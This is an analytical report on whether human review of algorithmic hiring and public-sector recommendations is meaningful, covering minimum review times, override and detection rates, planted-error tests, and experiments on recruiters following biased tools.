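A fixed minimum review time would have some advantages. Suppose the law required 30 seconds for each applicant before a decision could count as human. Reviewing 1,000 people would take at least eight hours and 20 minutes, so no employer could claim to have done it in ten minutes. Regulators could check compliance from the software's logs without working out what the recruiter was thinking. Employers unwilling to spend a working day on the review would have to treat the rejections as automated decisions and provide the required safeguards.

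Employers could meet a legal minimum review time of 30 seconds per file without any real review. A recruiter could open a file, answer an email and come back when the time was up. Vendors could make this easier by disabling the "reject" button until a timer ran out, so that every logged review met the minimum. If the minimum applied only to the average, a recruiter could rush through 999 files and raise the average by leaving one more open overnight.

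The rule would also waste time on easy cases, since a recruiter would have to wait 30 seconds before rejecting an applicant for a lorry-driving job who has no licence. Managers might also come to treat the minimum as the normal time, so that a recruiter who wanted three minutes for a complicated application might have to explain why 30 seconds had not been enough. Something similar may have happened at Cigna, where the company described its handle times as averages but some doctors understood them as limits.

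Regulators could use short review times to decide which employers need to produce more evidence. An Amsterdam court expected Uber to show what its reviewers had contributed, and a regulator could ask the same of an employer whose recruiter approved 50 people in ten minutes. If the employer claimed that the recruiter had reviewed all 1,000 applicants in that time, the regulator could reject the claim without further evidence, because ten minutes allows less than a second per applicant.

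## What a high rate of agreement with the system shows

A log of the recruiter's work can also show how often the recruiter disagreed with the tool. In the 1,000-applicant example, the tool in effect makes 1,000 recommendations, 50 to invite and 950 to reject, and the recruiter accepts them all. The override rate, the share of recommendations that reviewers change, is therefore zero. Rubber-stamping would produce that rate, but a careful recruiter with an excellent tool might also change nothing.

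### The ICO's 2019 advice

In *Automated Decision Making*, an ICO blog post of April 2019, ICO staff Binns and Gallo advised that reviewers should not "routinely" apply a system's recommendation to people. They explained that people might agree too readily with complex systems because of automation bias or "lack of interpretability", which means that reviewers can't understand an output well enough to challenge it.

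According to Data Protection Report, a legal blog that summarised the post, an organisation's regular risk reports should flag reviewers who routinely agree with the system and cannot show that they have genuinely assessed its outputs. The law may then treat their decisions as solely automated. Because both conditions matter, a recruiter who agreed with 995 out of 1,000 recommendations can answer the regulator if they have notes on the applications, but not if they have only ticks.

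The advice also recommended training reviewers to be sceptical and telling them roughly how often the system could be wrong. Reviewers can then compare that rate with how often they overrule the system. A recruiter who knows that the tool misjudges about one applicant in 20 but has changed none of its last 1,000 recommendations has probably missed some mistakes.

Binns and Gallo wrote about the old Article 22, but their advice is still relevant because the ICO regards the new law as clarifying its earlier position.

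### Why the override rate is not enough

An override rate depends on how often the tool is wrong, what share of its errors the reviewer catches, and how often the reviewer changes a correct recommendation. The share of errors caught, called the detection rate, is the one that shows whether the review works.

Suppose the tool makes 1,000 recommendations and 50 (5%) are wrong. A careful reviewer catches 80% of the errors (40) and wrongly changes 1% of the 950 correct recommendations (9.5 on average), for a total of 49.5 overrides, or about 5%. A rubber-stamper catches 5% of the errors and wrongly changes 0.1% of the correct recommendations, for an override rate of about 0.35%, so in this example the override rate easily distinguishes the two reviewers.

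Now suppose the employer buys a better tool that gets only five recommendations in 1,000 wrong. A reviewer who still catches 80% of the errors, and wrongly changes 0.1% of the correct recommendations, makes about five changes. That override rate of 0.5% is almost the same as the rubber-stamper's. In a single batch of 1,000, chance could easily reverse which reviewer has the higher rate.

A high override rate can also mislead. A reviewer who changes 5% of recommendations at random has the same override rate as the careful reviewer in the first case, but catches only 5% of the errors and wrongly changes 47 or 48 correct recommendations.

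| Reviewer | Wrong recommendations in 1,000 | Errors caught | Correct recommendations changed | Override rate | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful, weaker tool | 50 | 40 | 9.5 | About 5% | 80% |
| Rubber-stamper, weaker tool | 50 | 2.5 | 0.95 | About 0.35% | 5% |
| Careful, better tool | 5 | 4 | 1 | About 0.5% | 80% |
| Random changes, weaker tool | 50 | 2.5 | 47.5 | 5% | 5% |

The general formula is:

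override rate = (error rate × detection rate) + (share of correct recommendations × rate of wrongly changing them)

Anyone who knows only the override rate has one equation with three unknowns, so they cannot work out the detection rate.

If the tool's error rate is known, the override rate puts an upper limit on the share of errors a reviewer caught, because a reviewer can't catch more errors than the number of changes they make. If an audit finds that 5% of recommendations were wrong and the reviewer changed 1%, the reviewer caught at most a fifth of the errors. A low override rate is therefore much stronger evidence of rubber-stamping when separate evidence shows that the tool is often wrong. An employer also needs separate evidence that its tool is accurate, because it can't use high agreement to prove accuracy and then use accuracy to explain the high agreement.

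It also matters whether the reviewer's changes affect people on the shortlist or people left off it. If a recruiter drops five of the 50 and reinstates nobody, the override rate is 0.5% across all 1,000 applicants, but 10% for people on the list and zero for the 950 left off it. An employer that reports only the overall figure conceals this difference. If the software then replaces the five with the applicants ranked 51 to 55, the log may contain ten changes, although the recruiter chose only five of them.

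All of this assumes we can tell which recommendations are wrong. In hiring, the most practical definition of a wrong recommendation is probably one that a competent person would change after reading the whole application. Competent recruiters disagree about middling candidates, though, so some overrides are just differences of opinion.

### Testing reviewers with known errors

An employer can measure the detection rate more directly by giving reviewers some cases it knows are wrong and counting how many they catch. The Dutch regulator's draft guidance suggested such tests. In the UK, the closest official suggestion is in the ICO's *Human review*, part of a toolkit for auditing AI systems. It lists as an option "mystery shopping exercises" that provide deliberately misleading information "if the human disagrees with the AI". The regulator may therefore be thinking mainly of reviewers who give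 up a correct objection under pressure.

A test for shortlisting should include both wrong selections and wrong rejections. The employer could put some plainly unsuitable candidates among the 50 shortlisted and some strong ones among the 950 rejected. A recruiter who never opens a rejected file will miss all of those strong candidates, even if they catch every unsuitable one on the shortlist.

Suppose a recruiter catches 14 of 20 known errors. The detection rate is 70%, but the 95% confidence interval (using Wilson's method, which is common for small samples) runs from roughly 48% to 85%. The recruiter might be missing half of all errors or only about one in seven. An employer with a pass mark of 70% still wouldn't know whether the recruiter met it. If the recruiter caught 140 of 200 errors, the interval would narrow to between 63% and 76%.

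A test of 20 cases can identify the worst reviewers. If someone catches only one of the 20, the confidence interval for their catch rate runs from about 1% to 24%, far below what careful review would achieve. But a test this small can't show that a review is good, and it shouldn't be used to decide which of two reasonable recruiters is better.

Using only the tool's natural errors would take much longer. If the tool gets 0.5% of its recommendations wrong, an employer needs about 4,000 of them to collect 20 errors, and someone has to find all 20 before the employer can calculate what share the recruiter caught.

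The result also depends on which errors the employer chooses for the test. The ICO's *How do we ensure individual rights in our AI systems?*, which predates the 2025 Act, explains that machine-learning systems can go wrong on "outliers", people whose circumstances differ substantially from those in the training data. An outlier might be a good engineer who spent ten years in the army. A nurse wrongly placed on a shortlist of engineers is much easier to spot, so a test made up of errors like that would give a misleadingly high detection rate.

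Complaints are another source of evidence. The same guidance tells organisations to monitor how often they change automated decisions after people challenge them, and employers could do this for reviewed decisions too. If recruiters changed five recommendations and later challenges led to ten more corrections, the recruiters caught at most a third of the known errors. But rejected applicants seldom learn enough to complain, so a lack of successful challenges is weak evidence that the reviewers missed nothing.

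### The limits of planting false cases in live hiring

Twenty false candidates on a list of 50 would make the list useless, and the recruiter would soon notice. An employer could instead put two on the list for each of ten vacancies, but this might take a small firm years. Each false candidate also needs a believable CV, and a recruiter who looks them up online may find nothing.

Planting errors also makes them more common. Two false candidates among 50 is an error rate of 4%, while the tool's own rate might be 0.5%. Recruiters who keep finding mistakes may look harder, and the test would then overstate how many they catch in normal work.

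The main ethical problem with the test is harm to real applicants. An invented candidate on the shortlist takes the place of someone who would have been 50th. That person loses an interview unless the employer removes the invented candidate and gives the place back before sending invitations. Changing a real applicant's grade is worse, because if the recruiter misses the error, the employer may reject someone over a score it knew to be false. In both cases, the employer has to hold back every email until it has undone the test.

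False cases can also affect later shortlists if the system learns from reviewers' choices. Dayforce's software, for example, can start learning from a few dozen of a recruiter's choices, and a few false cases could make up a noticeable share of those choices. The ICO toolkit warns more generally that inappropriate actions by reviewers can introduce errors into a system's future decisions. An employer should keep false cases out of the training data.

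It seems fair to tell recruiters that tests happen, without saying when. If recruiters are disciplined for missing a case, they may protect themselves by overriding any recommendation that seems slightly doubtful. This would raise the detection rate but also overturn many correct recommendations, so the employer should count both.

An employer can avoid most of these problems by running the test on old applications. No applicant loses an interview because of the test, and using 200 cases becomes practical. However, recruiters know they are being tested, so the result shows how well they can review applications rather than how well they review them on a busy afternoon.

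### Poland's profiling of unemployed people

Published detection rates for systems in use are much harder to find than override rates. One of the best-documented override rates comes from Polish job centres, which used software between 2014 and 2019 to sort unemployed people into three "profiles". The profile determined what help someone could get, such as training or a subsidised job.

*Politics and algorithmic articulation of law* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur, 2025) describes how the software used 24 answers to recommend a profile. Eight came from existing records, and a caseworker entered the other 16 during an interview. The software gave each answer points and added up the points with a secret formula. The caseworker made the final choice, but corrected the recommended profile in fewer than 4% of cases.

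AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, written before the system closed, cites early statistics that put the figure at just under 1 in 100. The two figures may cover different periods, but both are low. According to AlgorithmWatch, staff mostly lacked the time to consider decisions in detail, and they feared repercussions from supervisors if someone later questioned a decision. Caseworkers had to justify their choice only if it differed from the software's recommendation.

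The people who used the software didn't think it was good, even though they accepted at least 96% of its recommendations. In an official evaluation, 44% of local job centres said that profiling was useless in their daily work, and 80% concluded that the system should change.

There are also good reasons to doubt the recommendations. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur found that the ministry had tuned the formula to put 20% of people in the first profile, 60% in the second and 20% in the third, without any statistical analysis of what those people needed. It later changed the targets to 15%, 70% and 15%, which it estimated would affect how the software classified more than 10% of unemployed people.

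If each of those people had one appropriate profile, the old and new formulas cannot both have been right about them, so at least one formula must have been wrong about more than 5% of all unemployed people. Caseworkers who changed fewer than 1% of that formula's recommendations would have caught less than a fifth of its errors. This bound is rough because the early statistics may come from when the other formula was in use, but catching so few errors is hard to reconcile with careful review.

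The errors mattered because, according to AlgorithmWatch, about 30% of people were in the third profile, for which job centres had little to offer in practice. The rules gave them no right to challenge the computer's decision or to ask for a person to intervene.

However, the override rate probably understates how much caseworkers influenced the results. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur report that some caseworkers chose the answers they entered to steer the software towards a different result. The log would record these cases as agreement, even though the caseworker had disagreed with the software and changed the result. In many areas the computer's result was also in effect the decision, while in others staff used it as one part of a broader assessment. The national figure can't show which kind of office a person visited.

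Recruiters can also steer the results. If the tool lets them choose how much each trait counts, they can adjust the weights until a candidate they like reaches the top 50, then approve the list without any overrides. An employer that wants to know how much its recruiters contributed should therefore record changes to the inputs and settings as well as the final clicks.

### The Home Office's immigration enforcement tool

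The UK Home Office uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) to recommend cases to immigration officials and the next action to consider in each. An official can accept or reject each recommendation.

Privacy International's *Automating the hostile environment* (October 2024) analyses documents that the charity obtained after a year of freedom of information requests. It found that officials have to give an explanation if they reject a recommendation but not if they accept it, and that they have less time to reverse an acceptance than a rejection. Privacy International asked what would stop officials under pressure from rubber-stamping recommendations when rejecting them is so much more work.

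The ICO's *Decision notice* of 11 November 2024 settled a dispute about releasing information on the IPIC tool, and it records the Home Office's account. The department said that it sets no targets for acceptances or rejections and encourages staff to reject a recommendation when the action is not appropriate. Accepting a recommendation has no effect until an official enters the action in the main casework system. The Home Office denied that IPIC is an automated decision-making tool or uses profiling, and said that the tool only suggests which case to deal with next.

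The ICO accepted this explanation, but it was deciding whether the department could withhold documents, not whether officials' reviews were meaningful. The department's best point is that the second step gives officials another chance to stop a mistake. How much this helps depends on whether they think again at that stage or just copy the action across. The lack of targets removes one source of pressure, but rejecting a recommendation still takes longer than accepting it.

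The Home Office also checks a random sample of the data or rules every year. This check could reveal a faulty rule, but not whether officials notice faulty recommendations. A test with known errors or an audit of accepted cases would show that. The department's explanation did not include an override rate.

On 18 August 2025, Privacy International complained to the ICO about IPIC and a second tool, which recommends whether people on immigration bail should keep wearing a GPS ankle tag. Its *Complaint against the UK’s automated recommendation tools in immigration operations* argues that the human review is inadequate and that some of the decisions may be solely automated. Computer Weekly's *ICO investigates lawfulness of algorithms used in immigration enforcement* reported that the regulator was investigating, and that the Home Office used the tagging tool for more than 1,700 reviews over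 80 days in 2023, or about 21 a day.

In its announcement of the complaint, Privacy International quotes lawyers who say that officials sometimes accept IPIC's recommendations without giving reasons. We would expect this if the software doesn't prompt them for reasons. An official who considered a case for 20 minutes would then leave much the same record as one who clicked at once, so the missing reasons don't show that those officials failed to think. But the department lacks the evidence that the ICO called for in its 2019 advice.

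### How extra work produces agreement

Requiring an explanation for each rejection can lower a reviewer's override rate even if they notice just as many errors. The careful reviewer from the first case above notices 40 of the tool's 50 errors. If accepting takes one click but each rejection needs a five-minute explanation, explaining all 40 would take three hours and 20 minutes. If the reviewer has only an hour for this, they can reject 12. Ignoring any correct recommendations they change, their override rate falls from 4% to 1.2% and their detection rate from 80% to 24%.

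The reviewer will presumably spend that hour on the clearest errors and approve the borderline cases. The software's choice then stands in most of the close cases, where a second opinion would be most useful.

Fear of blame has a similar effect. When a decision turned out to be wrong, a Polish caseworker who had followed the software could say so, but one who had overridden it was responsible for the mistake and had justified it in writing. The ICO advised in 2019 that reviewers should be confident that nobody will penalise them for overriding the system. A manager who queries every override but no acceptances undermines that confidence, even without punishing anyone.

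Organisations have good reasons to ask for written explanations, which discourage favouritism and help developers find out what the tool gets wrong. HSToday's *ICE Risk Assessment Process Not Consistent Says OIG* summarises an inspector general's audit of a risk tool at US Immigration and Customs Enforcement. The agency released 3% of the people the tool had recommended detaining, including 328 it had classified as a high risk to public safety. In 71% of the sampled cases, staff had not sufficiently justified releasing someone against the recommendation.

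An agency should be able to explain those decisions. However, a sample of releases can only reveal unjustified releases. It would miss cases in which an officer accepted a recommendation to detain someone who should have been released. Staff who know that auditors look mainly at departures from the tool have another reason to agree with it.

Employers could create the same imbalance while trying to follow the regulator's advice. In its toolkit, the ICO tells organisations to log each override and the reasons for it. It separately asks them to log what reviewers considered in making their final decisions. An employer that does only the first will have a record of why reviewers disagreed with the system, but nothing to show that they thought before agreeing with it.

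Recruitment software can make disagreement harder even when it doesn't require recruiters to explain an override, because rejecting applicants in bulk can take far fewer steps than reinstating one. If moving the applicant ranked 400th onto the shortlist takes five minutes and rejecting all 950 takes ten seconds, an override rate of zero is poor evidence that the recruiter agreed with the rejections. A regulator that asks for the override log should also ask to see how many steps each choice takes.

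## Experiments on how people follow algorithmic hiring recommendations

Experiments can show what reviewers would have chosen without the tool, which an employer's logs can't, because researchers decide which recommendations people see and can give a comparison group none. The main hiring experiments seem at first to contradict each other. In one, people copied a biased tool's recommendations almost exactly, while in another, professionals mostly ignored the advice.

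Some of the confusion comes from using "automation bias" for three different mistakes. A recruiter might follow a wrong recommendation, for instance by inviting someone whose CV the tool misread. They might overlook a good candidate because the tool left that person off the list. Or they might accept the tool's advice when it fits a stereotype and question it when it doesn't, which researchers call selective adherence. A recruiter who is good at avoiding one of these mistakes can still be prone to another.

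### People who copied a biased tool

For *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) recruited people online in the United States to screen CVs and analysed 528 participants' choices. In each round, participants had four minutes to read a job description and five CVs, then chose three candidates to interview. Four of the CVs were about equally good. Names and club memberships suggested that two of these belonged to White men and two to Black, Asian or Hispanic men, depending on the group. The fifth CV was written for a different occupation.

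The researchers simulated the "AI", so they could set its bias. Each person did one round without recommendations, one with balanced recommendations, and two in which the tool favoured one racial group, moderately in one round and severely in the other.

For high-status jobs, such as construction manager, participants without recommendations chose mostly White candidates 49% of the time. That rose to 90% when the tool recommended only White candidates and fell to 9% when it recommended only non-White candidates. Participants followed a moderately biased tool even more closely. One version favoured White candidates about 74% of the time, and participants who used it favoured them 75% of the time.

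Having a low opinion of the tool did little to protect people from its bias. Among those who called its recommendations poor, severe bias towards non-White candidates still cut the chance of choosing mostly White candidates for high-status jobs by about 45 percentage points. This analysis was exploratory, so it is weaker evidence than the main result.

No single recommendation in the experiment was clearly wrong, because the four serious candidates were about equally good, so the 90% figure doesn't measure how often people accepted wrong recommendations. Someone who had to leave out one of the four could reasonably use the tool to break the tie. The bias showed only in the pattern of recommendations, and each participant saw just two biased rounds.

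The tool also never recommended the unqualified candidate, so we can't tell whether people would have approved an obviously bad choice. Wilson and colleagues treated choosing that candidate as a sign of inattention and dropped the 345 rounds, out of 2,300, in which it happened. The results therefore describe people who were paying at least some attention. That makes them more worrying for employers, who often have many similar candidates and may assume that an attentive reviewer will remove a tool's bias.

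The participants were not professional recruiters, the candidates were all men, the CVs were written by AI, and nobody's job was at stake. In the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025), senior author Aylin Caliskan says that privacy concerns make real hiring data "almost impossible" to get. The round without recommendations always came first, so practice or tiredness might explain some of the change. They probably don't explain much, because the balanced round came in random order among the biased ones and its results did not differ significantly from those of the first round.

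### Recruiters with better and worse tools

In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua had earlier tested whether a better tool makes professional recruiters less careful. The paper begins with a simple model. A correct decision is worth 1 to the reviewer. Checking an application takes some effort, C, and always reveals the right answer. The reviewer therefore checks only if the probability that the candidate is good, given the tool's output, is between C and 1 − C.

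In the model, a weaker tool can lead to better decisions. Suppose C is 0.2. If the tool leaves the reviewer 85% sure, accepting its advice is worth 0.85 and checking is worth 0.80, so the reviewer accepts the advice and is wrong 15% of the time. If a weaker tool leaves the reviewer only 75% sure, checking is worth more, so the reviewer checks and always gets the right answer.

Dell'Acqua hired 181 freelance recruiters at their usual hourly rates, with a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. Each assessed 44 applications for a software engineering job, judging only whether the applicant's maths was good enough for an interview. Dell'Acqua built the applications from the records of people who had taken an international test of adult skills, so he knew each applicant's real maths score.

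Each recruiter was randomly assigned either no tool or a tool that was right about 75% of the time, about 85% of the time, or always. Those with a tool knew roughly how accurate it was. The first 12 applications were practice, with feedback after each decision. The figures below cover the other 32 applications and exclude 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

| Tool | Tool's own accuracy | How often recruiters followed it | Recruiters' accuracy | Seconds per application |
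|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 72% | 20 |
| Weaker | About 75% | 53% | 75% | 30 |
| Better | About 85% | 74% | 74% | 19 |
| Perfect | 100% | 85% | 85% | 19 |

For recruiters with a tool, the last two columns add Dell'Acqua's estimate of the tool's effect to the average for recruiters without one.

Recruiters with the weaker tool spent about 11 seconds longer on each application than those with the better tool. They were right one percentage point more often, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.52). The difference is clearer, though still borderline (p = 0.05 or 0.06), on a ten-point scale that also accounts for how confident recruiters were in each decision.

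The phrase "falling asleep" is also slightly misleading. Recruiters with the better tool spent about as long on each application as those with no tool, and clicked to open its sections about as many times. The experiment's evidence that a good tool made recruiters lazy is weaker than its evidence that a mediocre one made them work harder.

Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, quotes Ethan Mollick's book *Co-Intelligence*, which says that recruiters with high-quality AI made worse decisions than those with "no AI at all". In Dell'Acqua's results, recruiters with high-quality AI did about two points better than those without AI, although that difference was not statistically significant either.

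The table also shows that the better tool was right about 85% of the time on its own, but only 74% of the time after recruiters reviewed its advice. From the accuracy and agreement figures, we estimate that in every 100 applications, recruiters caught about eight of the tool's roughly 15 mistakes but also overruled about 18 correct recommendations.

The same calculation for the weaker tool implies that recruiters caught nearly all of its mistakes, which is hard to believe when recruiters without help were wrong 28% of the time. The figures for how often recruiters followed each tool are regression estimates and may be imprecise, but the 11-point loss with the better tool doesn't depend on them.

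The model doesn't predict this loss, because in the model a reviewer who makes an effort always finds the right answer. Real recruiters often missed it, and even those who knew that their tool was almost always right overruled it about 15% of the time. Experienced recruiters benefited less from the perfect tool than inexperienced ones (11 points compared with 17), apparently because they were more willing to trust their own judgement.

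The experiment shows that a reviewer can open each application, think about it and disagree with the tool, and still make the shortlist worse. This doesn't mean that an employer would do better without reviewers. The task had one criterion and a known answer, which suits software. A recruiter filling a real job also has to consider things the tool may not measure, such as whether an unusual career break matters.

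### Professionals who gave the advice little weight

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre on whether professionals would correct a discriminatory tool. The 1,411 participants worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. The HR professionals chose whom to hire from 12 pairs of applicants, and the bankers chose whom to lend to.

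The applicants in the hiring version were real people who had earlier added up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes. The HR professionals saw each applicant's gender, age, nationality, education, income and interview score, and earned more if the person they hired had done more sums correctly.

About a third of the professionals had no tool. Another third had a "generic" tool that used gender and nationality. It strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The rest had a "fair" tool that ignored both. The researchers told participants which kind they had, and warned those with the generic tool that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. Both tools showed how much each of an applicant's characteristics had contributed to the grade.

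Despite the warning, the professionals were no less likely to follow the discriminatory tool than the fair one. But they didn't follow either tool closely. Even when the tool put one applicant two grades above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Most of them would have earned significantly more by always following the tool's recommendations.

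Small effects can still change who gets hired. Without a tool, the professionals favoured women over men with otherwise similar profiles. With the fair tool, this preference disappeared, and with the generic tool it turned into a preference for men. The generic tool also led to discrimination against Italians. The Commission reported in the EU Policy Lab's *Fair decision making* (2024) that overseers "largely ignored AI advice", and the EU Policy Lab (2025) later warned that human oversight may perpetuate discrimination. Both can be true because a slight influence in the same direction, repeated over thousands of choices, can change the average without changing most individual decisions.

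The experiment greatly simplified hiring. Participants saw six characteristics for each candidate instead of a full CV, and the job was adding up numbers, which few employers hire people to do. Some participants doubted that software could grade an interview, which may be why they discounted its advice. The 13 professionals interviewed afterwards said they saw their role as representing their employer, and they showed no willingness to challenge its guidelines. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to overrule a tool.

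Earlier research is also mixed. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) reports six experiments in which ordinary people followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm. But Dell'Acqua cites Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) on "algorithm aversion", in which people avoid an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even when avoiding it is the wrong choice. Recruiters may be sceptical from the start. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) cites an earlier study in which recruiters trusted recommendations from human experts more than those from AI.

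Whether participants had seen the tool make mistakes may explain part of the difference between the hiring experiments. Dell'Acqua's recruiters had eight practice applications in which they could see their tool's mistakes, while the participants in Wilson and colleagues' experiment chose between similar candidates and had little chance to notice any. Recruiters in ordinary work get little feedback, so they are probably closer to Wilson's participants. This can't be the whole explanation, though, because the professionals in Italy and Germany complained about the lack of feedback and still gave the advice little weight.

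### Advice that fits a stereotype

A reviewer's overall agreement with a tool can hide very different treatment of different groups. Suppose a tool wrongly rejects 20 men and 20 women, and the recruiter reinstates ten of the men but only two of the women. The recruiter has corrected 30% of the errors but made the outcome less equal, because 18 women and ten men remain wrongly rejected.

In the best-known test of this pattern, *Human–AI interactions in public sector decision making* (2023), Alon-Barkat and Busuioc showed people a prediction about a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence. Some thought an algorithm had made the prediction, and others thought a human expert had. If people trusted software too readily, the first group should have followed the prediction more often, but it did not.

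In a second experiment, the researchers also varied the teacher's ethnic background. People were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. Whether the advice came from an algorithm or a person again made no significant difference. This suggests that the problem was prejudice in how people used the advice, and that replacing the software with a human adviser would not have solved it.

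The finding may not apply to all officials. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc did not find selective adherence when they repeated the test with Dutch civil servants. They ran it soon after a scandal over discrimination in childcare benefits, which may have made officials unusually alert to the risk.

Hiring experiments give only limited support to the idea that people follow advice mainly when it fits a stereotype. In Wilson and colleagues' experiment, participants followed a tool that favoured non-White candidates for high-status jobs about as closely as one that favoured White candidates. The main exception was among people who said the recommendations were unimportant to them. Severe bias that matched common stereotypes changed their choices by 4% on average, while severe bias in the opposite direction changed them by 49%. Wilson and colleagues suggest that people may find familiar kinds of bias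 easier to notice. They also cite a German experiment in which 260 people chose between candidates with German and Turkish backgrounds and relied less on recommendations they recognised as biased.

Gaudeul and colleagues asked the professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment beforehand which kinds of applicant they favoured, and the answers helped predict whom they chose. The researchers conclude that people overrode the fair tool to favour applicants who matched their preferences. However, preferences had about the same influence on people who had no tool, so although the tool didn't stop people from acting on their preferences, it doesn't seem to have made anyone more prejudiced.

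Making the tool fairer may achieve less than an employer expects. The fair tool reduced gender bias in the final choices but not nationality bias. Kaya and Bogers describe another study in which people chose from gender-balanced lists. This reduced gender bias for some professions, but not for others in which people had strong preferences.

### Candidates the tool left out

Participants in these hiring experiments saw five candidates together, two together or one at a time, and the applicants the tool disfavoured were always shown to them. In the 1,000-applicant example, the recruiter would have to go looking for the 950 applicants left off the shortlist. The experiments therefore probably understate how often reviewers overlook candidates.

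The closest evidence comes from Kaya and Bogers's study of a live system at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, where Kaya works. Jobindex's recruiters search a database of more than 180,000 CVs for people to contact about a vacancy. Since 2023, a tool has first shown them 100 recommended candidates. They can use or skip this list, and can then search the database themselves. The data cover 58,765 vacancies between April 2023 and July 2025.

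Kaya and Bogers divided the selection rate for women in the database by the rate for men, so a ratio of 1 means equal rates. If Jobindex had automatically contacted the tool's top candidates, the ratio would have been 0.70. Recruiters who skipped the list and searched for themselves reached 0.81, and those who used the list reached 0.85. The highest ratio, 0.88, was for candidates recruiters found by searching after looking at the list.

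This is the best evidence in favour of human review, and it comes from professionals doing their normal jobs. But the comparison between using and skipping the list is weak because recruiters chose whether to use it for each vacancy, partly according to the industry and how difficult the job seemed. If they skipped the list more often for jobs that mostly attract men, that alone could lower the ratio for searches without it.

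A comparison within the same vacancies avoids this problem. Where recruiters used the list, automatically contacting the top candidates would have given a ratio of 0.71, while the candidates recruiters chose from the list had a ratio of 0.79. The recruiters' choices therefore made the result more balanced.

A more balanced list isn't necessarily a better one, because the ratio doesn't measure who was suited to each job, and Jobindex doesn't know whom the employers hired. The recruiters' screens also hid names, photos and gender, which many employers' systems show. Searching beyond the list was a normal part of these recruiters' work because they had to find people to contact, but a recruiter asked to approve 50 names has much less reason to search.

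### Whether speed makes people follow the tool

None of these studies isolates speed as a cause, so they can't confirm that a recruiter with 12 seconds for each name will rely on the tool more than one with two minutes, though that seems obvious. Wilson and colleagues gave everyone the same four minutes, or about one minute for each qualified candidate. The time limit was meant to be realistic, but no group had more or less time, so the experiment can't show what difference the limit made. It does show that people can copy a tool's bias even when they have five times as long per candidate as the recruiter in the example had for each shortlisted name.

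Dell'Acqua varied the quality of the tool and recorded how long recruiters took, but he did not vary the time available. Recruiters with the weaker tool were slower and, on one measure, more accurate than those with the better tool. The extra seconds may have improved their accuracy, or distrust of the tool may have made them slow down and think harder.

Jobindex tells its recruiters to spend less time on each vacancy in busy periods, and Kaya and Bogers suggest this as a plausible reason why the gender ratios in the company's data varied from month to month. They did not test this explanation, and the mix of vacancies may also change in busy periods.

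To test the effect of review time directly, researchers could give recruiters the same applications and tool, with the same known mistakes, and randomly assign some recruiters 12 seconds per candidate and others two minutes. If the group with more time caught more of the mistakes, the extra time would be the likely cause. The researchers should also record which files the recruiters opened.

Such a test would be even more useful with professional recruiters and a language model that explains its rankings in words. None of the experiments described here used such a model. The tools in the Joint Research Centre's experiment gave reasons, but only as plus and minus signs beside each characteristic. A fluent paragraph about why someone is a good fit might persuade people more easily, or it might give them specific claims to check against the CV.

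Recent hiring experiments don't necessarily test whether recruiters catch an AI's mistakes. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI in recruitment, describes a field experiment by Jabarian and Henkel that compared AI and human interviews across 53,660 applications. Human recruiters made the final decisions, and the AI interviews led to more job offers, more people starting work and better short-term retention. This suggests that AI can gather useful information for recruiters, but it doesn't show whether they would have noticed if the AI had recommended the wrong person.

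None of these studies applied a legal test. Brookings' *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions*, by the researchers who ran the *No Thoughts Just AI* experiment, argues that rules calling for a human in the loop fall short because people can't adequately identify and correct a tool's bias. That is a fair criticism of relying on such rules to prevent discrimination, but a review could leave a tool's bias in place and still pass the test in Article 22A. Participants in the experiment had time to read the CVs, could choose any candidate, and made their choices before anything took effect. An employer whose recruiters worked like that and had suitable training would have a reasonable case that they were meaningfully involved, even if their shortlists were as biased as the tool's.

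## Whether better review procedures can fix the problem

Participants in the hiring experiments often missed a tool's mistakes or copied its bias, even with time to read and freedom to disagree. An employer could respond by improving the review, or it could conclude that no review will be good enough and ask whether to use the tool at all. Green (2021) argued in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* that governments should start with that question.

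Ben Green examined 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and other papers on how officials should use algorithms. Twenty restrict "solely" automated decisions, 14 stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven require human input to be "meaningful". He writes about public bodies but notes that much of his analysis also applies elsewhere.

### Green's case against relying on reviewers

Green starts from the premise that people can't reliably do what these policies expect of them. The policies that call for "meaningful" oversight say, much as the ICO does, that reviewers should understand the algorithm, have the authority to overrule it, and consider all the relevant information. Green doubts that any of these requirements helps much.

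American judges can already depart from pretrial risk scores. They often do so to detain people the algorithm recommended releasing, and they are often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score. Explanations meant to help reviewers understand a tool can make them trust it more even when it is wrong. Reviewers who try to consider everything still tend to give extra weight to whatever the algorithm emphasises.

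Green thinks the task itself is part of the problem. An organisation buys an algorithm because it is expected to predict better than the staff, then asks the same staff to check its predictions, which he argues is harder than making them.

This evidence shows that reviewers often fail, but it doesn't show that they can't succeed. Green himself cites child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who overrode many of an algorithm's errors. The recruiters at Jobindex chose a more gender-balanced group than their tool would have. A recruiter can be useful without predicting better than the tool, because they may notice something in an application that the tool misread or ignored. Green accepts that it is an open question how far oversight could improve with better design.

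Green then argues that policies requiring oversight do harm if the oversight doesn't work, because they let a government adopt a tool it wouldn't otherwise trust by promising that an official will check the results. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges use COMPAS, which predicts whether defendants will be arrested again, as long as the judges kept their discretion. It upheld one man's sentence, reasoning that the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green objects that a score is pointless if it never changes a sentence, and has to be good enough to rely on if it does.

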